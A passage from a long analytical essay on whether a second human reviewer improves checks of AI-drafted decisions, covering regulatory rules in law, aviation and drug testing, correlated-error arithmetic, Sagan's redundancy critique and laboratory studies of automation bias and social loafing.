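None of these three laws requires a second person before a decision takes effect. Even the person who handles an appeal may be the first human to look at the case. An employer gains little under these laws by adding a second reviewer, because a decision falls outside the rules on automation if one competent person actually makes it.

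Colorado may come closer to requiring a second person. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that rules proposed there in August 2026 would strengthen workers' and applicants' right to meaningful human review, with more emphasis on the independence of the review and the authority to override an adverse outcome. A reviewer independent of the warehouse manager would be a real second person. But like much of the protection in Colorado's law, this review would come only after the adverse outcome.

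### Second-person rules in drug laboratories and aircraft hangars

Industries where a small mistake can kill people have required second checks for decades. Their rules specify what the second person does in more detail than the AI Act does.

The federal regulation 21 CFR 211.194 requires American drug manufacturers to keep a laboratory record of the sample, method, raw data, calculations and results when they test a product. The person who performs each test signs or initials the record. A second person then signs or initials it to show that they have reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with the standards. Because the second signature certifies only the review, the analyst cannot treat it as a substitute for running the test properly.

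The words "original" and "completeness" would have helped the clerk. The human resources adviser approved a letter, which she could do just by reading it. If she had been signing for the completeness of the original record, she would have had to open the personnel folder, which contained both the September decision and the occupational health note.

The laboratory rule selects tests by category. It covers every test needed to show that a drug meets its specifications, without requiring anyone to rank them by risk first. An employer's list of documents that always need two approvals, as suggested in the previous section, would work the same way. Selecting by category is simple and leaves little to argue about, but easy cases take as much reviewing time as difficult ones.

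Under 14 CFR 121.369, an airline's manual must designate the maintenance work that needs a separate inspection, including at least any work that could endanger the aircraft's safe operation if done improperly or with the wrong parts. That would cover reconnecting a flight-control cable but ordinarily not replacing a reading lamp. This standard is close to the severity threshold in the previous section's test. The airline writes its list before the work begins, so a mechanic in a hurry cannot decide that a job is minor.

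The companion rule, 14 CFR 121.371, requires inspectors to be appropriately certificated, trained, qualified and authorised, and bars them from inspecting their own work. The airline keeps a list of each inspector's name, job title and permitted inspections. Inspectors work under the control of an inspection unit, and the manual must include procedures to stop anyone outside the inspection chain of command from countermanding their decisions, so a maintenance supervisor with a late aircraft cannot just tell the inspector to pass it. The warehouse adviser had no comparable protection if the manager outranked her.

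When this model is applied to AI-assisted content, it is unclear who did the work. If the AI is the mechanic, the manager is the inspector and his check satisfies the model. But the manager chose the materials, wrote the request and accepted the result as his own, so he could also be considered the mechanic, in which case someone else has to inspect the work. The second view fits the clerk's case better because the manager had already committed himself to dismissal when he read the draft, so he was partly checking his own decision.

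Drug regulation offers some support for the first view. For certain production steps, such as adding ingredients to a batch, 21 CFR 211.68 lets automated equipment replace one of the two people if one person checks that the equipment performed the operation properly. This exception does not cover the laboratory-record rule. A manufacturer can test a weighing machine against a known weight, but an employer has no equally simple way to check that a summary of an unusual personnel folder includes everything important.

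### Why lawyers sign alone

Court rules hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. The most recent is from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, which adopted a rule on AI-assisted filings on 20 November 2026, effective from 1 January 2027. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The check must also establish whether the cited decisions support the arguments they are cited for, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

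The certificate does not seem to require the signer and the checker to be the same person. A junior lawyer could look up the cases while a partner signs, but the partner would still have to answer for the work. The court can penalise the lawyer who signed, the client or both, according to РАПСИ. It can disregard an argument, strike out the document, dismiss the appeal, order payment of the other side's costs or start disciplinary proceedings.

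The Tenth Circuit had been dealing with the problem case by case. In December 2025 it ordered a litigant to state under penalty of perjury whether she had used generative AI in her filings, and to verify that every case she cited existed (Tenth Circuit, 2025). Two months later it fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 over a brief with invented cases (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, 2026).

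Florida's rule applies to every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), issued on 28 May, amended Rule 2.515 so that each signer represents that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already had to represent that they had read the document and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, there were good grounds for it. The new clause is not limited to the signer's knowledge and belief. A lawyer who cites a fictitious case in good faith, because an assistant said it was real, has still made an incorrect representation, although the court has discretion over the sanction and must hear the lawyer first.

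The court also stopped local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification requirements. It considered each requirement reasonable but thought that together they formed a patchwork. Florida lawyers therefore gain nothing by hiding their use of AI. The rule is narrower than the Tenth Circuit's in another respect, since an accurately cited case may still fail to support the argument.

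A rule can require several signatures but only one review. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from one federal trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires everyone who contributed to a filing to sign a certification that "the filer or another human" personally reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy. Five lawyers could all sign after only one person had reviewed the language. Each signer has a reason to ask whether someone did the review, but the order does not require a second reader.

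Connecticut's judges require filers to "independently verify" the citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. "Independently" here means without relying on the AI, which one person can do, whereas in a dual-approval system it would usually mean without relying on the other reviewer.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), England's legal regulator, puts the responsibility one level higher, on the supervisor. Its *Effective supervision guidance*, revised in June 2026 after a Court of Appeal ruling on delegated work, describes supervision as vital to good outcomes for clients. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* explains that staff without a practising qualification may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person, such as a solicitor,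 who keeps responsibility and control. Firms may use AI to help with supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work.

The solicitor does not have to read everything. The regulator says a solicitor could comply by supervising a personal injury team through set workflows, regular meetings and quality checks. It would reject an arrangement in which a solicitor with their own cases supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months. Under the guidance, the test is whether the solicitor controls how the work gets done. That makes sense for a large practice, but it means a letter may go out on a responsible solicitor's authority without any solicitor having read it.

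### Amazon's tiers

Companies can mix the two models by keeping one reviewer for most work and adding another where a mistake would do the most damage. Amazon did something like this in March 2026 after a series of outages in its online shop. Business Insider reported that the company introduced a 90-day rule requiring engineers to get two people to review a change to any of about 335 critical retail systems before making it.

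The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this and denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that one an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered any of the outages, including the one in which AI misled somebody. The tiering avoids this problem because it depends on which system a change affects, regardless of who or what wrote it. Like Florida's rule, it also gives staff no reason to hide their use of AI. But Amazon's choice is weak evidence that requiring two reviewers works, because Amazon introduced other safeguards at the same time.

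### The case for each model

The best argument for requiring a second person is that accountability can make someone careful without showing him what he has overlooked. The threat of a fine might have made the warehouse manager reread the letter, but the letter matched the summary, so it would have looked right again. A colleague who started with the folder could have found the September decision without suspecting that the manager was wrong. The airline rule covers good mechanics as well as careless ones for the same reason.

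By contrast, a person who is solely responsible, such as a Florida lawyer who signs alone, cannot assume that someone else checked and has no reason for social loafing. Holding one person responsible also costs less and makes it clear afterwards whose work went wrong.

The lawyers' rules suit the error that prompted them, because one person with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. A second reader adds little if the first has done that check. An omission, such as the missing health note, is much harder to identify with a quick lookup.

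Lawyers were responsible for their filings long before generative AI, but invented cases still reached the courts. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that when the Tenth Circuit proposed its rule, the court's clerk said lawyers already had to check their filings but some still failed to. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dropped a similar proposal after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. In England, the SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal.

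Nobody knows how many more false citations there would be without accountability, so none of this shows that it fails. Henderson reports researcher Damien Charlotin's finding that cases with invented citations fell worldwide in 2026. Charlotin attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. Fear of sanctions may be part of that awareness, but its effect can't be determined from the decline alone.

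An organisation can also have a second check and still make one person answer for the result. A federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, has a second law clerk review draft rulings before they reach him. The drug laboratory does it with separate signatures. In the warehouse, the manager could sign the statement "I have opened the record of each warning, and three are still live", and the adviser could sign that she had read the folder from the beginning for anything missing from the letter. Neither could easily assume that the other had done that job. The drawback is that each then has a reason to ignore the other's part, so both should check the source for the riskiest facts.

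### Who counts as qualified

The rules differ as much over who may check as over how many people must.

| Rule | Who must check or answer | Required qualification | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, face matches | At least two people | Competence, training and authority | The match |
| AI Act, employment systems | No set number of overseers | Competence, training and authority | The system's operation and output |
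| California, human involvement | One person | Can interpret the output and change the decision | The output and other relevant information |
| US drug laboratories | The analyst and a second person | Education, training or experience for the task | The original records |
| US airline maintenance | An inspector who did not do the work | Certificated where appropriate, trained, qualified and authorised by name | The designated item of work |
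| Tenth Circuit | A human checker, with a signer who answers | Not specified beyond being human | Authorities, quotations and support for the argument |
| Florida | Each signer | Entitled to sign the filing | The document and its legal authorities |
| SRA | One authorised person | Authorised to practise | The supervision of the work |

The airline rule is the strictest because it ties a named inspector to particular inspections. An engine expert is not automatically qualified to inspect flight controls. A comparable rule for dismissal letters would list who may check misconduct cases and who may check cases involving illness, since the adviser might know notice periods well but not recognise the importance of the hospital treatment.

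Court rules cannot be so strict, because courts have to accept filings from people without lawyers. Florida therefore holds lawyers and unrepresented litigants to the same representation about their citations. The headline of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) indicates that a stricter standard may apply when a lawyer is involved. Professional status is a rough guide to competence, though, since a paralegal who looks up every citation will find more invented cases than a lawyer who doesn't check.

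The rules also differ in the authority they give reviewers. The AI Act and California both require a person who can depart from the AI's output, but that person may not be able to stop a colleague. The manager could overrule the software, but the adviser might still have been unable to overrule the manager. Of these rules, the airline rule most directly protects the second person's refusal.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a check, although the SRA comes close by rejecting reviews that are months apart. The adviser with forty other letters to clear would formally satisfy most of the rules in the table.

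## The arithmetic of adding a second reviewer

A company that requires two reviewers to sign every dismissal letter may not know how many errors the second reviewer prevents. It can estimate the number with simple probability, using how often each reviewer misses an error and how often both miss the same one.

The most optimistic estimate comes from engineering. Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, imagines a car with two braking circuits, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. But this holds only if the circuits fail independently, meaning a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the other more likely.

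### When both reviewers miss an error

Suppose the manager and the human resources adviser each miss 30% of the real errors in dismissal letters, a miss rate, m, of 0.3. If they miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two reviewers would therefore let through 9 errors in 100, compared with 30 for one reviewer.

Correlated misses raise that figure. The correlation, r, is 0 when the reviewers miss errors independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. To calculate it, score each reviewer 1 for a missed error and 0 for a caught one. With equal miss rates, each score has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both reviewers miss, minus m², and r is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

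chance that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With a miss rate of 0.3, this comes to 0.09 + 0.21r.

| Correlation r | Both miss (m = 0.3) | Second catches what the first missed (m = 0.3) | Both miss (m = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.160 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.53 | 0.220 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.35 | 0.280 |
| 0.75 | 0.248 | 0.18 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.400 |

At r = 0.5, the pair misses more than twice as many errors as two independent reviewers would, but about a third fewer than one reviewer alone.

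Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that of 100 faulty letters, 75 contain a wrong statement and 25 leave out something important. Each reviewer misses 10% of the wrong statements and 90% of the omissions, or 30 errors in total. If they work independently, they will both miss about 21 of the same errors, nearly all of them omissions, and the correlation (r) between their misses is about 0.57. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a framework for auditing the errors of doctors and AI models, gives the example of mammograms, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

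The company would do better if the adviser searched for different errors. Suppose she ignores the letter's wording and only looks through the folder for facts the letter omits, and so misses 90% of the wrong statements but just 10% of the omissions. On her own she would miss 70 errors in 100, far more than the manager, but together they would miss only 9, so her miss rate alone is a poor guide to how much she adds.

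These figures are invented, but a company could measure its own by planting known errors in old letters and giving copies to both reviewers. If each reviewer missed 30 of 100 errors, and both missed the same 18, r would be about 0.43. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a similar paired audit and warns that hospitals would have to repeat it whenever the AI changes. Without such data, analysts have to choose a value for r. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe a standard method for estimating human error that sets the dependence between two failures at one of several fixed levels, from none to complete.

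### Adding social loafing

So far, we have assumed that each reviewer works as carefully with a colleague as alone. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey found that people checked less when they believed they shared the task, so a realistic calculation should allow for some reduced effort.

Suppose sharing the work raises each reviewer's miss rate from 0.3 to 0.4, while r stays at 0.5. The chance that both miss an error becomes 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. A reviewer working alone has a 0.30 chance of missing it, so the company is paying for a second review that catches only two more errors in every hundred. If each reviewer's miss rate rose above about 0.42, the pair would do worse than a single reviewer working alone.

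Loafing does less damage when the reviewers' misses are independent. At r = 0, each reviewer's miss rate could rise to almost 0.55 before the second reviewer stopped helping. A company that can't prevent loafing may therefore still gain from choosing reviewers who look for different things.

### Do AI drafts make the overlap worse?

There are reasons to expect a higher r when AI has drafted the document. Both reviewers read the same fluent text, without the clumsy sentence or obvious gap that might make one of them suspicious. If the AI's summary leaves out the occupational health note, neither reviewer will see it without opening the folder. Both may also have used the same tool for months without trouble and come to trust it equally.

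For AI-drafted office documents, this is still a hypothesis. The closest measurements cover different tasks, and they don't all support it.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the argument for software. An AI reviewer that checks AI-written code without a separate specification can examine only the code, so it cannot tell whether the code does what the customer wanted. The paper concludes from this that two correlated reviewers together miss about as many errors as either one alone. That is true only when r is close to 1, according to the formula above.

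Measured correlations between AI reviewers are lower. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific preprints and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. Across 45 pairs of systems, the correlation between the errors each system caught averaged 0.39. The correlation for misses is the same, so if two reviewers each missed 30% of errors, about 17% of errors would get past both.

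The experiment also gives some support to the idea that reviewers miss the same errors because they lack the source. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited works caught 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, which Zubeldia and colleagues attribute to the models already knowing that literature better. A model won't know from its training what an appeal panel decided about a stock clerk, though it may know a famous paper.

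Evidence from people suggests the opposite. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had 336 medical trainees classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant, with or without AI predictions. They then grouped the trainees into imaginary committees of three and compared the accuracy of each committee's majority vote with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. Shared errors lowered the committees' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points without AI, 2.3 points with AI help during diagnosis, and 6.4 points with AI help only during training.

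So a shared tool doesn't always increase shared errors. But the trainees could see the complete scan, while the warehouse reviewers relied on a summary that was missing part of the record. The AI was also right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%), while unaided trainees were right only 68% of the time, so it could correct mistakes that many of them shared. Even then, the trainees who had AI help only during diagnosis caught 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for those without AI help. A majority vote also differs from dual approval, where one objection is enough to stop a document.

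### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He described three causes: common-mode errors, in which one fault disables every component; social shirking, his term for social loafing; and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer.

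Sagan illustrates common-mode errors with jet engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights and a plane can fly on one, a single-engine plane crashes about 10 times in 10,000 flights. A second engine reduces this to about 8, but a third raises it to about 12. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines.

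A faulty AI summary that misleads both reviewers limits how much the second can help, but the fault existed before she was added. The engine fire is worse because the extra component creates a new danger. The equivalent in document review is a second reviewer who introduces an error, perhaps by "correcting" a true date or adding a false reassurance. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error, the first reviewer misses 30% of those, and the second catches 35% of what the first missed. She then prevents about one faulty letter for every 476 drafts. If she introduces a serious error more often than that, the company would be safer without her. Sending her changes back to the first reviewer before approval would reduce this risk.

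Sagan's illustration of shirking begins with one guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 each time was more plausible. The table shows the results under both assumptions if the guards fail independently and one effective guard is enough.

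| Guards | Effectiveness of each (Sagan) | Effectiveness of the group (Sagan) | Effectiveness of the group (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, a second guard improves security, which collapses only with larger groups. His example is therefore a better argument against a fifth approval than against a second. But it leaves out correlated misses. With r = 0.5, two guards who each miss 40% of attacks would both miss 28%, so the pair would be 72% effective, slightly less than one guard working alone.

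Bunn wrote that no public data showed how strong these effects were. He also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective, since guards who would run away if they expected to be overwhelmed may stand and fight as part of a larger force. Similarly, an adviser may be more willing to challenge a senior manager if she knows that a colleague will back her. But Bunn warned that facilities might add guards by making the existing ones work longer hours, which would tire them. A company runs the same risk if it gives its current reviewers twice as many letters.

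Sagan's example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The booster joint had two rubber seals, and managers at the company that made the booster dropped their objections to a cold-weather launch after an official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold weakened both seals. Similarly, the warehouse manager might start using AI summaries for complicated cases because human resources will check the letter. If 2% of drafts contain serious errors, one reviewer with a miss rate of 0.3 lets through 60 faulty letters in 10,000, while two reviewers with r = 0.5 let through 39. If the manager's new habits raise the error rate above about 3.1%, the company issues more faulty letters with two reviewers than it used to with one.

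Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three causes in a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-mode errors, modeled as guards who secretly worked for the attackers, made security worse as guards were added. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation did not backfire by itself. The model shows what follows from Sagan's ideas, but it contains no measurements of real guards.

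Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) are less pessimistic about backups. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, they agree that redundant parts rarely fail independently, because the same outside forces often act on all of them, but they find that a backup still generally makes failure less likely, at a cost.

We can seldom tell which cause was to blame for a real failure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently crashed because engineers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less thorough. But they may instead have worked carefully from the same drawings and missed the same fault.

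### When a second review pays

A second review is worth its cost when:

error frequency × first reviewer's miss rate × chance that the second catches what the first missed × loss > cost of review, delay and wrongful rejection

On the earlier figures, 10,000 letters contain 200 serious errors. The first reviewer misses 60, and the second catches 21 of those. If each faulty letter costs £50,000, the second review saves £1.05 million, or £105 for each of the 10,000 letters. If each faulty letter costs £5,000, it saves only £10.50 per letter.

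Suppose the adviser costs £40 an hour and spends half an hour on each letter, or £20 a letter. Delay costs another £10 on average. She also wrongly rejects 3% of letters, and each mistake takes £200 of staff time to sort out, adding £6. The second review therefore costs £36 a letter, which is easily worthwhile when the loss is £50,000 but not when it is £5,000.

The rule assumes that the first reviewer works as carefully as he did alone. If he doesn't, the company should compare the total number of errors one reviewer would miss alone with the total the pair misses. The following values use an error frequency of 2% and a miss rate of 0.3 for one reviewer working alone.

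| Conditions | Value per letter, £50,000 loss | Value per letter, £5,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, no loafing | £210 | £21 |
| r = 0.5, no loafing | £105 | £10.50 |
| r = 0.5, miss rate rises to 0.4 | £20 | £2 |
| r = 0.75, miss rate rises to 0.4 | −£40 | −£4 |

Loafing reduces the value from £105 to £20, which barely covers the adviser's time and is well below the full cost of £36. In the last row, the company would lose money even if the adviser worked for nothing. The company should find out whether its reviewers are loafing and missing the same errors before it argues about hourly rates.

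### Harms without a price and errors that are rare

The calculation also depends on whose loss the company counts. The Australian housekeeping supervisor whose employer dismissed her without consultation won A$1,162. An employer that counted only awards of that size could justify spending about A$2.44 on a second review, although losing a job costs the employee far more. Some harms, such as losing the chance to defend oneself before a decision, have no obvious price.

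If a second review costs £36 a letter and prevents 21 faulty letters in 10,000, the company spends about £17,000 to prevent each one. It can then ask whether it would spend that much to avoid wrongly dismissing someone. The severity test for high-risk content can help answer this, but managers still have to make a moral judgment, and they should not hide it in an estimate of legal costs.

If better AI cut the error frequency from 2% to 0.2% and nothing else changed, the value of a second review at a £50,000 loss would fall from £105 to £10.50. But reviewers would probably become less careful. Cymek and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people check a highly reliable system less because it has rarely failed. If each reviewer's miss rate rose to 0.5, the second review would be worth £12.50, slightly more than the £10.50 above, because the first reviewer would leave more errors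 for the second to find. At a miss rate of 0.9 it would be worth only £4.50, because the second reviewer would also miss nearly everything. A second reviewer adds most when errors are moderately hard to find.

### One reviewer with twice the time

Comparing two reviewers with one is not quite fair, because two reviewers also have twice the time. If the manager and the adviser might each spend half an hour on a letter, the company could instead give one of them an hour.

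The joint-miss formula also covers this case if r is the correlation between one person's first and second readings. That correlation is probably higher than the one between two people, because someone who misread a date once may well misread it again. If the miss rate is 0.3 on each reading and r is 0.8, one person reading twice misses about 26% of errors. Two careful people with r = 0.5 miss 19.5%, but two loafing people miss 28%, so one reviewer with an hour would catch more errors than they would.

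The single reviewer also saves time by learning the case only once. If it takes ten minutes to understand a personnel folder, two people with half an hour each have 40 minutes left between them for checking, while one person with an hour has 50. He could use the second half-hour differently, starting from the folder and looking for anything the letter leaves out, which should lower the correlation between his readings.

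Extra time won't help much if the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge or has already made up his mind. The warehouse manager had decided on dismissal before he read the draft, and might have spent the extra half-hour improving the prose. The adviser had no decision to defend, so the company would probably do better to have her review the letter alone, with the full hour and the folder, than to have them both approve it. The company could test this by giving the same faulty letters to pairs with half an hour each and to single reviewers with an hour, then counting the errors that get through.

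## Laboratory experiments on two people checking automation

Whether a second reviewer is worthwhile depends heavily on how much less carefully people check when they share the job. Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s, mostly by giving students a simulated cockpit or chemical plant with automation that is usually right. The experimenters decide when the automation will be wrong, so they know exactly how many errors there were to find, which an employer never knows about its dismissal letters.

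### Pilots, co-pilots and an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, begins with an experiment on people working alone. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges could not. The aid corresponds to the AI summary in the warehouse example, and the gauges correspond to the personnel folder.

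The aid did not flag 6 of the 100 events. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, while students with one missed 2.44. Skitka reports the two groups' accuracy as 97% and 65%, although missing 2.44 of six events gives an accuracy of about 59%. On six other occasions the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times.

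The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it gave correct directions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors and more commission errors. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An AI assistant could likewise improve a company's letters on average while making its staff worse at catching the errors that remain.

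Skitka's next experiment, published with colleagues in 2000, added a partner for some participants. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the displays but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties.

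Skitka also varied the training. She told some crews that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they must. She told a third group to verify the directives and also taught them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

The participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number, nor did the "Verify" prompt or telling people that they must check. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

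If one person obeys 3.25 of six wrong directives, two people who judge independently should obey only about 1.8, provided either can stop the action. Omission errors should likewise fall from 1.85 to about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very likely have detected differences that large.

It is less clear why the partner didn't help. Skitka did not record what the co-pilots were looking at, so they may have been loafing or busy doing multiplication. They also had no buttons of their own, so they had to persuade the pilot to act. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduced the bias.

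The AI Act requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, and the training result is modest evidence that such awareness can help and that an explanation works better than an order. But the trained students still obeyed more than two wrong directives in six, even though they had heard the explanation just before they started. A warning above every summary is weaker than that training. And since even the full training did not reduce omission errors, it might not have helped the warehouse manager find the health note.

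### Sharing the checks in Berlin

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin used a simulated chemical plant to measure checking directly. An automated system displays a diagnosis of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and its planned action. The participant can verify the diagnosis by clicking on two readings. The computer logs every click, so the researchers can see how often people check even when the automation is right.

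Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked less often and were more likely to miss a failure. But as Cymek and colleagues explain, people working alone checked almost everything, so the pairs had no room to do better. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) also found loafing, in a study of 46 participants. Loafing was lower in an added group who expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back afterwards.

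An employer would want to know how a pair's combined checking compares with one person's. Neither experiment tested this, but Cymek and colleagues did in 2016, with 36 participants, nearly all of them students. Each participant used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and monitored 144 automated diagnoses over 48 minutes. A diagnosis disappeared after five seconds if the participant did nothing. Partners sat on opposite sides of a partition, could not talk, and were told that only the team's result would count.

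People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses (78%), while people with a partner each checked 84.56 (59%). The researchers counted a diagnosis as covered if at least one partner had checked it, and pairs covered 125.00 on average.

If two people each checked 78% of the diagnoses and skipped them independently, both would skip about 4.9%, so together they would cover about 137 of the 144. The second person should therefore have added about 25 diagnoses but added only 13, so loafing eliminated roughly half of the possible gain. Overlap doesn't explain the shortfall, because two people who each checked 59% independently would cover about 119, slightly fewer than the real pairs did.

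The gain of 13 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person did not make the system more reliable. The data don't support so firm a conclusion. If the two groups were the same size, the experiment had only nine pairs and could easily have missed a real improvement. The trend over time is more worrying, because the pairs' clear lead in the first eight minutes mostly disappeared as the people working alone checked more and the paired participants checked slightly less.

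The researchers designed the experiment so that the automation never failed, to give learned carelessness time to set in. They therefore measured how many checks participants made rather than how many errors they caught, and a participant who skipped half the checks missed no errors.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) tested how well people found automation failures. Across two experiments, people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. The exception was a group who expected individual feedback after the session. They checked about as much as the people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

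Even with a 25% drop, two people who miss failures independently should together find more than one person working alone, unless that person finds more than about 89% of them. So either the people working alone were very good, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to show a modest gain.

The feedback result is the most useful for an employer, because participants only had to expect feedback for it to work. The warehouse company could tell the manager and the adviser that it will record separately which errors each finds. It would then have to give them feedback, since staff who never receive any will soon stop expecting it. To score the two fairly, it would also need to plant errors, as in the paired audit described earlier.

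### When one person checks after the other

The partners in these Berlin experiments worked at the same time, whereas the clerk's letter went to the manager and then to the adviser. *Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) studied checks made one after the other, and is the closest laboratory match to dual approval. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the design. Participants again handled three tasks at once, including quality control of chemical products, which they did either alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second. The second checkers could not see their partner's verdicts in one experiment, but in the other they saw the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right.

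Neither checker loafed in the blinded experiment, though Cymek and Manzey had expected both to. When the verdicts were visible, the second checkers verified far fewer products than people working alone. They checked less over time and missed more of the defects their partner had overlooked. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone, so they weren't just shifting their attention to where it was needed more. The first checkers worked as hard as people without a partner, which fits the idea that people loaf less when a colleague can judge their work.

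In both experiments, the pair checked more products and found more defects than one person did. This is expected if the first checker works as hard as he would alone, because he finds everything that one person would have found, and even a lazy second checker can only add to that unless she undoes a correct finding. In the 2016 experiment, however, both partners put in less effort than they would have alone.

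This is only limited reassurance for the warehouse company. The adviser saw the manager's approval before she began, and second checkers in the laboratory loafed under that condition. The pair's advantage in the laboratory also depended on a conscientious first checker, but the manager read the letter once and softened a sentence. The evidence suggests that hiding his verdict would have made her more likely to check properly.

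*Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) reports much the same result with documents. Conte and Jacobs gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a chain of checkers. By Cymek's account, people who received a document from a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors than people checking alone, while those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. This suggests that the better a manager's record is, the less carefully the adviser may read his letters.

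Second checkers seem to be influenced more by what they see of a colleague's work than by the colleague's reputation. Cymek describes a study of materials testing in which some second inspectors were told that their partner was highly experienced, while others were told only that they had a partner. The two groups found the same number of flaws. The supposed expert had caught only 66% of the flaws, and the inspectors could see that many remained.

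### A replication without competing tasks

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the 2022 results would hold if people had no other task. Participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. They had to uncover each image bit by bit with the mouse, so their mouse movements showed how much of it they inspected and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets, nine in each quarter of the session.

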